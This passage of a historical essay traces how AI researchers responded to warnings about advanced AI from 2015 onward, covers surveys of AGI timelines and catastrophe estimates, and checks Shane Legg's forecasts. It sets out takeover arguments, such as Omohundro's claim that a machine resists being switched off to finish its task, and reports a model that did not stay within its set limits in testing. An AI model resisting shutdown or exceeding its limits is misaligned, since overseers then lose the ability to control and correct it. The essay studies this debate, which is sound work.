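Selman, who had helped to write both, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that an AI takeover was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should try to define the problem, as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. Viktoriya Krakovna, another founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost only about superintelligence.

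This was almost certainly the article that Bengio sent to his group, since it ends with a correction that Krueger's email mentions. Krueger now remembers it as a criticism of the letter, but its writer called the letter even-handed and mainly attacked other journalists for sensationalism. In the correction, which came after Musk gave the institute $10 million, the writer admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Selman and Krueger had read the same documents but understood the documents' purpose differently, which may be why so many people were able to sign.

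### Four leaders in their own words

Bengio's main public complaint in early 2015 was about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He told Popular Science, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, that it could turn away investors and students, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers.

LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called questions about the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprinted his remark that most people who asked whether an AI might remove its own safeguards were not AI researchers, "or even computer scientists". He considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but said that people should still think about it and set up ethics panels, which he compared to the bioethics panels that existed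 before genetic engineering was common.

The most famous remark came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu. In an early 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years. Ng repeated the comparison for years, including at a conference in March 2016. There he added that he did not mind other people setting up committees to study the danger but did not want to join one (Fortune, 2016).

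Hinton's remarks in 2015 differed from the views of these three, though people often group him with them. At a Royal Society conference in London, a reporter for The New Yorker overheard him telling Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". Hinton added that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton answered, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." Bostrom then asked why he did the research at all. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer's remark about the atomic bomb.

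The reporter asked Hinton afterwards whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can, because biology has wired its mother to respond, but that otherwise there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

Hinton rejected the early date but agreed that people would struggle to control something more intelligent than themselves, which is a central step in the argument for danger. The harm he named was misuse by governments, and he did not mention extinction. He was therefore not an early predictor of existential risk, but he did not dismiss the danger either.

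### Politeness from 2016

A year after the mailing-list argument, Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio for MIT Technology Review in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* and asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI. "Absolutely," Bengio said. "We ought to be talking about these things." But he thought some people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress, and said machines were still very stupid. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment than about a takeover.

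*Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), a LessWrong post of extracts, counted Bengio among the sceptics with Ng and LeCun. Krakovna objected that the three were sceptical in different ways. In Krakovna's account, Ng thought human-level AI was absurdly far away and forecasts beyond five years useless, while LeCun and Bengio thought it was far from imminent but approved of people working on long-term safety. Jacob Steinhardt added that it was unproductive to put such researchers on anyone's "side".

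Krueger, by then a doctoral student with Bengio, wrote in the same thread that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times, and that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all changed their views. He saw "tremendous progress" in how machine learning researchers regarded existential risk, but doubted it would be fast enough.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2016 conference workshop gave researchers a respectable way to work on the subject, but few seem to have become worried. Krueger later described telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that was cool and start describing their own research. He felt that they thought he belonged to a cult and were politely changing the subject.

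### "Too far away"

One of the two objections in Ng's comparison with Mars is that dangerous AI is very distant. His evidence was that machine translation programs had been trained on practically all the world's parallel English and Chinese text, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet translated worse than people. He concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly new ideas.

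This is good evidence that something was missing in 2015, but it does not show how long researchers would take to find it. They were poor at judging this even over short periods. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the network only associated words with objects and did not understand the images, though he admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing.

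Stuart Russell liked to tell his colleagues about Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. The story shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but it is a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong. Selman could point to a longer record, in which AI's most exciting applications had remained ten or twenty years away for decades.

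Even a distant arrival might not justify waiting, because the right time to begin also depends on how long the safety work takes:

latest starting year = year of arrival − years of work needed

If Hinton was right about 2070 and learning to control a superintelligence takes 60 years, people should have begun in 2010; if it takes ten, they could wait until 2060. Bostrom feared that this work would take longer than building a superintelligence. He opened his book with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector and put off learning how to tame it until they have found an egg. Many articles that answered him by listing what AI could not yet do overlooked how long this work might take.

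Ng also objected that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said much the same. Etzioni had written a short paper on these questions decades earlier and decided they were too remote to think about usefully. This objection is harder to answer. Legg had partly agreed with it in 2011, when he doubted that anyone could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. By 2016 researchers could point to problems they could study in existing programs, but nobody knew whether solutions for a cleaning robot would still work for a superintelligence.

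### "Science fiction"

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote in January 2015 that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people was "purely science fiction". *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) gives his technical reason, which is that some problems connected with human intelligence are NP-complete. The time that every known method needs to solve such problems exactly can grow explosively as they get bigger.

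For example, a program that must try every combination of n yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Selman likewise argued that more resources do not automatically bring an explosive increase in the ability of self-improving machines.

This is a serious objection to an unlimited intelligence explosion, and Legg had already allowed that self-improvement might be impossible for a similar reason. But the brain faces the same mathematical limits and manages with approximate answers, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without examining every possible game of Go. To surpass people, a machine would only have to find better approximations than they do, and the theory of NP-completeness does not determine how much better those approximations can be.

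Bengio objected on practical grounds, saying in 2016 that self-improvement was "not how AI is built these days", because machines learned slowly from millions of examples and improved only in specialised ways. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) agreed in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, that deep learning's successes were in narrow tasks and that its algorithms did not improve themselves in the loop Good had imagined. They also argued that progress came in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts" rather than exponentially.

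All three described the systems of the time correctly. But unanticipated spurts were also what worried people who wanted to prepare early. And AlphaGo Zero soon showed that a program can learn quickly when it generates its own examples. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2015) objected to the explosion metaphor itself, mocking the idea that researchers were handling a kind of "Smartonium" that would blow up if they collected enough of it. But Good's argument depended on machines becoming better than people at designing machines, not on a critical mass.

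### "A machine has no wish to rule"

Etzioni said that people who feared AI had confused intelligence with autonomy, and that a smart computer would not have a will of its own or create its own goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly thought the pessimists were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines, which might just as well develop with no desire to dominate anyone. Shermer (2017) quoted him with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

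Ng similarly argued that researchers were not on a path to sentience. Ramez Naam, a writer and former Microsoft manager, added on Marginal Revolution that nobody would have a reason to build a sentient machine. He argued that drivers want a car that navigates well and follows instructions, not one that has opinions and might ask for more pay.

These replies answer films about resentful robots but not Omohundro's argument, in which the machine needs no ambition, resentment or consciousness, only a task that it cannot finish if someone switches it off. That argument applies even to Naam's obedient car, which would still have to plan a route and deal with obstacles. Etzioni's objection was stronger for systems that do not act, such as a network that sorts photographs. It would have been enough if people had built only such systems, but DeepMind was already training programs to act in games and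 planned to use them in the real world.

### "A distraction"

Some researchers thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful. Ng told a deep learning summit in January 2015 that the worst case was widespread unemployment, not killer robots, as InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported. By 2017 he was saying that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the problem of lost jobs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Littman listed more urgent concerns, including trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations.

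The programmer Maciej Cegłowski feared that long-term worries would draw attention away from the ways people could already misuse AI. He also compared believers in superintelligence to members of religious movements who expect the world to be transformed soon. *Response to Cegłowski on Superintelligence* (2017) calls the fear of distraction misplaced, and there is little sign that safety research took money from other work. Musk's $10 million for safety research was small compared with the roughly $500 million that Google had paid for DeepMind.

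Public attention was limited, and in this case the critics were right that long-term fears drew it away from near-term issues, although the press was mostly to blame. The 2015 open letter was meant to raise issues such as whether a mortgage company's software might violate an applicant's privacy, but the headlines were about killer machines. Bostrom had the opposite worry when researchers began to take an interest in ethics, which was that privacy, jobs and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

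### Did nearly everyone dismiss the danger?

Krueger says that almost everyone he talked to about the risk at first mocked him or called him a fear-monger. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had a different impression. His May 2015 post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered Naam's article, which had quoted only sceptics. He complained that critics kept raising their demands. In 2007, he wrote, they had asked for anyone who believed in the risk besides "random Internet crackpots", and once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, they asked for real experts.

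Alexander listed senior researchers who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from AI, or both. He named ten living researchers, as well as Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

| Researcher | Field | View that Alexander cited |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | General AI | Capable machines with the wrong values might end the species |
| David McAllester | Machine learning | Machines will inevitably design better machines, which could be very dangerous |
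| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and become their heirs |
| Shane Legg | AGI | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s, with serious risks afterwards |
| Steve Omohundro | Machine learning and vision | Advanced AI will tend to develop dangerous drives |
| Murray Shanahan | Cognitive robotics | The singularity is both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity |
| Marcus Hutter | Theory of AI | Competing machines might make individual lives suddenly less valuable |
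| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | An intelligence explosion within decades if trends continue; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | A significant chance of human-level AI within our lifetimes, and it will not be under our control |
| Andrew Davison | Robot vision | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20 to 30 years, with implications he was not very optimistic about |

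The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it doesn't show that worry was common. Alexander went looking for such people, and his criteria included anyone who expected a singularity, even someone who welcomed it, as Moravec did. Apart from Legg, Schmidhuber was the only person on the list best known for neural networks. He comes close to the joint claim, although in the remarks Alexander quoted he does not say that neural networks would cause the explosion. Krueger spent his time among deep learning researchers, so he and Alexander may both have accurately described the people they knew or read.

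A list of concerned researchers could achieve little in a laboratory like Krueger's, as Russell's reception shows. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, which should have been enough to show that at least one serious researcher was concerned. But Krueger recalls that the people around him wrote Russell off as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had displaced, which let them dismiss him without answering his argument. Russell said that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public were privately starting to take the issue very seriously, but he did not name them.

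Alexander also argued that the two camps hardly disagreed. By his account, both sceptics and believers said that a few bright people should probably start preliminary work but that nobody should panic or ban research. LeCun's support for ethics panels fits this account, as do Horvitz's views. Horvitz doubted that a virtual receptionist could turn into something that takes over the world, any more than a kite could evolve into a 747, but he still thought that even a small chance justified some effort.

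This understates the disagreement. In the same year, Krueger asked his colleagues for a "radical refocusing of research", which would take far more than a few bright people. LeCun called an uprising very unlikely, while Legg had ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Alexander was right that the disagreement was partly about when to start. He traced it to whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, and he saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions understood that possibility.

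### Why were they so dismissive?

One explanation is that researchers were protecting the reputation of a young field. Deep learning had only just become respectable, and Bengio openly worried about losing students and investors. Krueger thinks researchers did not want to hear that their decades of work might be bad just as it was starting to succeed. Self-interest probably made their public statements sharper. But if it were the whole explanation, Bengio should have sounded more worried in private than in public, and by Krueger's own account he did not. Hinton's answer to Bostrom suggests that curiosity, rather than self-interest, kept him working despite his fears.

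Past cycles of hype gave researchers another reason for skepticism. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," LeCun wrote in 2013, before Bostrom's book. Someone who had lived through one of those collapses would dislike excited talk about superintelligence, whether the prediction was paradise or extinction. Bengio complained as much about companies that claimed AI was almost here as about people who feared it. However, past exaggeration is a much better reason to distrust confident forecasts of AGI than to be confident that it is hundreds of years away.

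Many of them also sincerely thought that AGI was distant. Etzioni told The New Yorker that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, although Legg, by then at Google, had been predicting it for 2025. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor, said it was "eons away". But Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had seen "gaping holes" in the field 25 years earlier, no longer thought it obvious that any components were missing. In Bostrom's poll, researchers had given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, far sooner than the hundreds of years Ng had suggested.

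Predictions still varied enormously when Martin Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, asked leading figures in AI for the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving. Kurzweil said 2029 and Rodney Brooks said 2200. Bengio refused to give a date. He compared research to climbing a hill and finding another behind it, and said it was impossible to tell how many more advances were needed. This uncertainty was a good reason to doubt Legg's date, but it did not support Ng's.

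## What did surveys of experts show at the time?

Kurzweil and Brooks gave Ford dates 171 years apart. Several groups had polled experts to find out which view was more common. In 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The results were unpublished until *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) included a selection. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. Only nine (7%) expected it within 25 years, as Legg did.

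Most later polls asked people for the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. This let them say that it might come soon without predicting that it would.

### The people and the questions

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported the answers of 35 participants, a response rate of about 41%. The participants included philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers, and most had thought about the subject a good deal. Sandberg and Bostrom defined a human-level machine as one that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

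Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed nearly the same question to researchers in 2011 and 2012. Legg's June 2011 answers come from this series. Kruel later reworded the question to ask about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), he interviewed 37 people, and 20 of them gave all three dates. He did not try to draw a representative sample, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for their median dates.

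Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers from 549 invitations, or 31%. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these might have put some people off.

| Group | Answers | Median date for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
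|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The last poll was the largest and the closest to deep learning. In May and June 2016, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The milestone they were asked to predict was much harder to reach, since unaided machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

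### How far out was Legg?

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Oxford conference, January 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2012 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors only | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | Not given |

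The dates in the last row count from 2016 and come from an average of everyone's probability curves. The other group figures are medians.

Legg's 50% date was 7 years earlier than the median in Kruel's interviews, 12 years earlier than Müller and Bostrom's overall median, and 22 years earlier than the medians for the Oxford conference and the most-cited authors. It was 33 years earlier than the 50% date from the machine learning researchers of 2016, though part of that gap comes from their harder target.

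The Oxford poll allows the best comparison, because Legg answered almost the same question five months later. He thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028, while the earliest 50% date from any Oxford participant was 2030. The median participant gave it a 10% chance by 2028. Legg's own 10% date was less unusual, since at least one participant had chosen 2015.

Müller and Bostrom's overall medians probably make experts look closer to Legg than they were. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The overall medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% date, so this hardly affects it, but 16.5% did for the 90% date. Counting those answers as later than any year would have made the 90% median later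 than 2075.

These polls also provide little evidence about whether experts expected neural networks to lead to human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to a human-level machine and let people tick as many as they liked. About 40% ticked artificial neural networks, slightly fewer than ticked cognitive science, algorithms from neuroscience or "integrated cognitive architectures", which combine several kinds of program. About a third ticked methods that nobody yet knew. People's choices had no clear relation to the dates they gave, so someone who expected human-level AI by 2040 did not necessarily share Legg's expectation that deep learning would lead to it.

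### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the average forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked the rest a similar question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the average forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for automating all tasks, but it was 77 years later. Respondents also put the automation of one particular job, AI research, between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. Perhaps people think of separate abilities when they read "task" and of a whole person when they read "occupation". In any case, many respondents can't have had a settled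 date in mind.

A smaller change in the question also affected the answers. Some people named the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the probability for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. The two forms should produce the same curve, but naming years gave earlier dates, shortening the wait by around 30% according to the survey's own regression. Legg, the Oxford participants and Müller and Bostrom's respondents all named years, so this effect doesn't explain why Legg's dates were earlier than theirs. But all of them might have given later dates if asked for probabilities instead.

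Forecasts also differed greatly by the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, and those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and number of citations did not predict the dates. The average of 45 years depends partly on how many respondents came from each region.

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 in the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, and 2042 in the edition published in September 2026.

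### Answers about danger

The typical machine learning researcher in 2016 thought advanced AI carried some risk of disaster. In a confidential survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes. The median was 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", 10% for a bad outcome, 25% for a good one and 20% for an extremely good one.

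Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an existential catastrophe a mean probability of 18%. A few very high answers can raise a mean, so this figure is not directly comparable with a median of 5%. The two technical groups gave 6% and 8%, much less than the people from the philosophy and AGI conferences. At the Oxford conference, many participants each gave a lot of weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they did not divide simply into optimists and pessimists.

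Thomas Dietterich later argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He was talking about a later edition of the survey, but the 2016 edition also gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who has never thought about the matter may enter 5% just because there is a box to fill in. The low figure is therefore better evidence that researchers would not rule out a catastrophe than that they had estimated its probability.

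Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about why advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. Most respondents accepted the problem but thought it could wait, a view close to what LeCun had said in public and far from what Krueger wanted.

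Kruel's interviews show some of the reasoning behind such numbers. He asked the others, as he had asked Legg, about extinction from "badly done AI", which he defined as an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably safe. Most who answered thought extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a specialist in knowledge representation, wrote "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin of the University of Maryland gave 0.001, and Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, gave less than 1%. But Michael Dyer was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

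Some experts who thought the danger was low did not think human-level AI was far off. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave a 50% chance that machines could do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He also gave a 90% chance that such a machine would make itself vastly superhuman within five years, but only a 0.01% chance that AI would cause human extinction during the century. Michael Littman, who later called a machine takeover "purely science fiction", gave 2050, 2062 and 2112 as his three dates. His 50% date, 2062, was within a year of the 2016 survey's. He thought human-level machines were realistic within a lifetime, so he can't have dismissed a takeover only because he thought they were far off.

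Schmidhuber accepted more of the argument for danger than most. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (Kruel, 2011), he put the probability of extinction from badly done AI at "low for the next few months". He thought it quite likely that an AI could improve itself to far beyond human level in hours or days within the next few decades. He also thought that attempts to make every AI friendly "seem doomed", because once someone published a working recipe, many users would give their machines conflicting goals. But he cited his Gödel machine rather than neural networks. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. So in this interview he did not predict that deep learning would lead to both artificial general intelligence and existential risk.

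### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, one of the critics of Bostrom's book, had the main professional association for AI send a single question to 193 of its Fellows, who are senior researchers. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

- in the next 10 years: 0%
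- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review that September as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the Fellows as agreeing with him.

One of those Fellows, Stuart Russell, had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and one of Grace's co-authors, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and that people can worry about something they expect in 40 years, as they do about climate change. They added that he could equally well have announced that 75% of experts thought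 superintelligence inevitable.

They also argued that the new answers agreed with Müller and Bostrom's survey. More than half of that survey's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, so one would expect most Fellows to put superintelligence even later. Bostrom himself thought the medians in his survey gave too little probability to late dates, and his book did not depend on AGI being near.

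Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could show, but their figure for the danger needs some care. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. This combines outcomes that are bad on balance with an existential catastrophe, to which they gave an average probability of 8%. The figure is also based on only 29 responses.

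Etzioni's poll does count against the other half of the joint claim, because only six of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence by 2041 and none expected it by 2026. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, but he did not explain how asking Fellows about dates could measure their concern.

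### The people who did not answer

Low response matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose a fraction r of the experts reply, a share p of them hold some opinion, and a share q of the others hold it. The true share is then

rp + (1 − r)q

About 21.5% of the people contacted for the 2016 survey responded, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. The share among everyone contacted would be about 10% if none of the nonrespondents agreed and about 89% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey answers alone can't rule them out.

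Grace and colleagues left the subject of the survey out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to accept. They also compared respondents with a random sample of those who had not replied. The respondents had somewhat shorter careers, 8.6 years against 11.1, and fewer citations. Neither career length nor citations predicted the dates people gave, so these differences probably did little to distort the forecast. The comparison can't detect differences in opinion unrelated to career or background.

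Selection bias was a bigger problem in the earlier polls. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their participants were self-selected and that some had come together and probably shared views. Two-thirds of the answers to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire came from conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer and told them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of these came from the group of most-cited authors and gave earlier dates than that group's average, but this is hardly enough to show that the experts who didn't reply agreed with those who did. Kruel also reported in June 2011 that most of the experts he had written to had not answered.

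A reader of the Schmidhuber interview suggested that people who work on AGI might give early dates because they expect the methods they are developing to succeed or fail within a few decades, and give too little weight to methods that nobody has thought of yet. Müller and Bostrom's polls fit this suggestion. The group polled at the AGI conferences gave a median date 8 to 10 years earlier than the other three groups did.

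But this kind of selection does not explain Legg's date. The participants in the 2012 AGI conferences were the closest thing to a larger sample of the like-minded people he had mentioned to Shulman. Most of them did technical work, yet their median date for a 50% chance was 12 years later than his.

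## How have the predictions held up?

By late 2026, most of the dates Shane Legg had set in his forecasts had passed. His forecasts are easier to check than most people's because he usually gave a year and sometimes a number. The most important one cannot be judged yet. Legg gives even odds that a basic form of AGI will exist by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

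### Supercomputers and desktops

In December 2009 Legg predicted that the fastest computer would perform about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020. His measure was LINPACK, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, in which a machine solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. Japan's Fugaku led the ranking in June 2020 with 0.42 × 10¹⁸, according to RIKEN's *Japan's Fugaku gains title as world's fastest supercomputer* (2020). It reached 1.42 × 10¹⁸ on a separate test that allows less precise arithmetic, which is usually good enough for neural networks.

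Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first listed machine to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on LINPACK, as TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) announced that May. China may have got there earlier. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that by many accounts China had two such machines, one running for more than a year, but had submitted neither for ranking. Going by the listed machines, Legg's prediction was less than a year and a half too early. It required speeds to double every 14 months, but they had doubled about every 16 or 17 months since 2008.

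His forecast of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks much worse. In November 2026 the fastest supercomputer, China's LineShine, reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸, and all 500 ranked machines together totaled about 2 × 10¹⁹, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The record would have to increase 45 times in three years to meet his forecast, but it has only doubled since Frontier.

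But the chips have been going to AI data centres instead. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI that found the two largest AI data centres together have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the two sites have a combined peak of about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. By this measure, the industry passed Legg's figure well before 2030. The comparison favours Legg, though, because it multiplies the number of chips by their advertised peak speed, while LINPACK measures the speed a whole machine sustains on one problem.

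Legg's Halloween talk of 2009 also assumed that desktop computers with 10¹⁵ operations a second would be widely available by the early 2020s. Wood did not mention a numerical precision in his report of the talk, and the verdict depends on it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599. At 32-bit precision it performs 0.083 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*. At 8-bit precision it reaches 0.66 × 10¹⁵, or 1.32 × 10¹⁵ with sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero but counts them as done. (Wccftech lists both figures.)

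A small desktop machine that Nvidia released in October 2025 has the same gap. Techzine's *Nvidia launches compact DG Spark workstation* gives its speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4-bit precision but only 0.031 × 10¹⁵ at 32-bit. Legg used 32-bit figures for graphics cards in 2009, and by that standard the RTX 4090 fell short by a factor of twelve. Low precision is arguably the fairer test because neural networks can work with it, although training them usually requires more precision than running them.

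Moravec's forecast of the price of computing power was fairly accurate. He thought 10¹⁴ operations a second would match a human brain, and he expected that speed to cost about $1,000 some time in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 graphics card came close in both speed and price.

### Proto-AGI, safety theory and an arms race

At the end of 2011 Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 researchers had trained networks to do each of these things, but nobody had combined them all in one system. The closest match came in May 2022, when Reed, Zolna and colleagues at DeepMind described Gato in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato was a single transformer that captioned pictures, chatted, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It could not hear, and even if it counts as a proto-AGI,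 Legg's prediction was more than two years too early.

DeepMind did not take Gato much further. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022), Gwern Branwen blames the success of ChatGPT, after which Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory and had the combined group build a rival language model. Later chatbots could see and hear but mostly did not control bodies. Researchers developed the ingredients of Legg's proto-AGI, but got the most impressive results without combining them as he had expected.

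His forecast that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s was right, though fairly safe, since hardly anyone was working on one in 2009. There was still no such theory in September 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. By then developers had practical methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, but none could guarantee good behaviour.

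Legg's warning about an arms race is harder to judge, partly because he said only that one might happen. In 2011 he feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might secretly panic. Branwen calls the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large technology companies. But they panicked in public, because they were afraid of losing to a competitor, and the race was under way before most researchers had started to worry. Legg's warning was still more accurate than Branwen's mid-2022 prediction that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to release their models directly, which Branwen now calls his most important mistake.

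| Forecast by Legg | What happened | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 | First listed machine in May 2022 | Narrow miss | TOP500 |
| Desktops at 10¹⁵ by the early 2020s | October 2022, at 8-bit precision with sparsity | True only at low precision | Wccftech |
| Proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | Gato in May 2022, without hearing | More than two years too early | Reed and colleagues |
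| No practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s | Still none in late 2026 | Right | Reuters |
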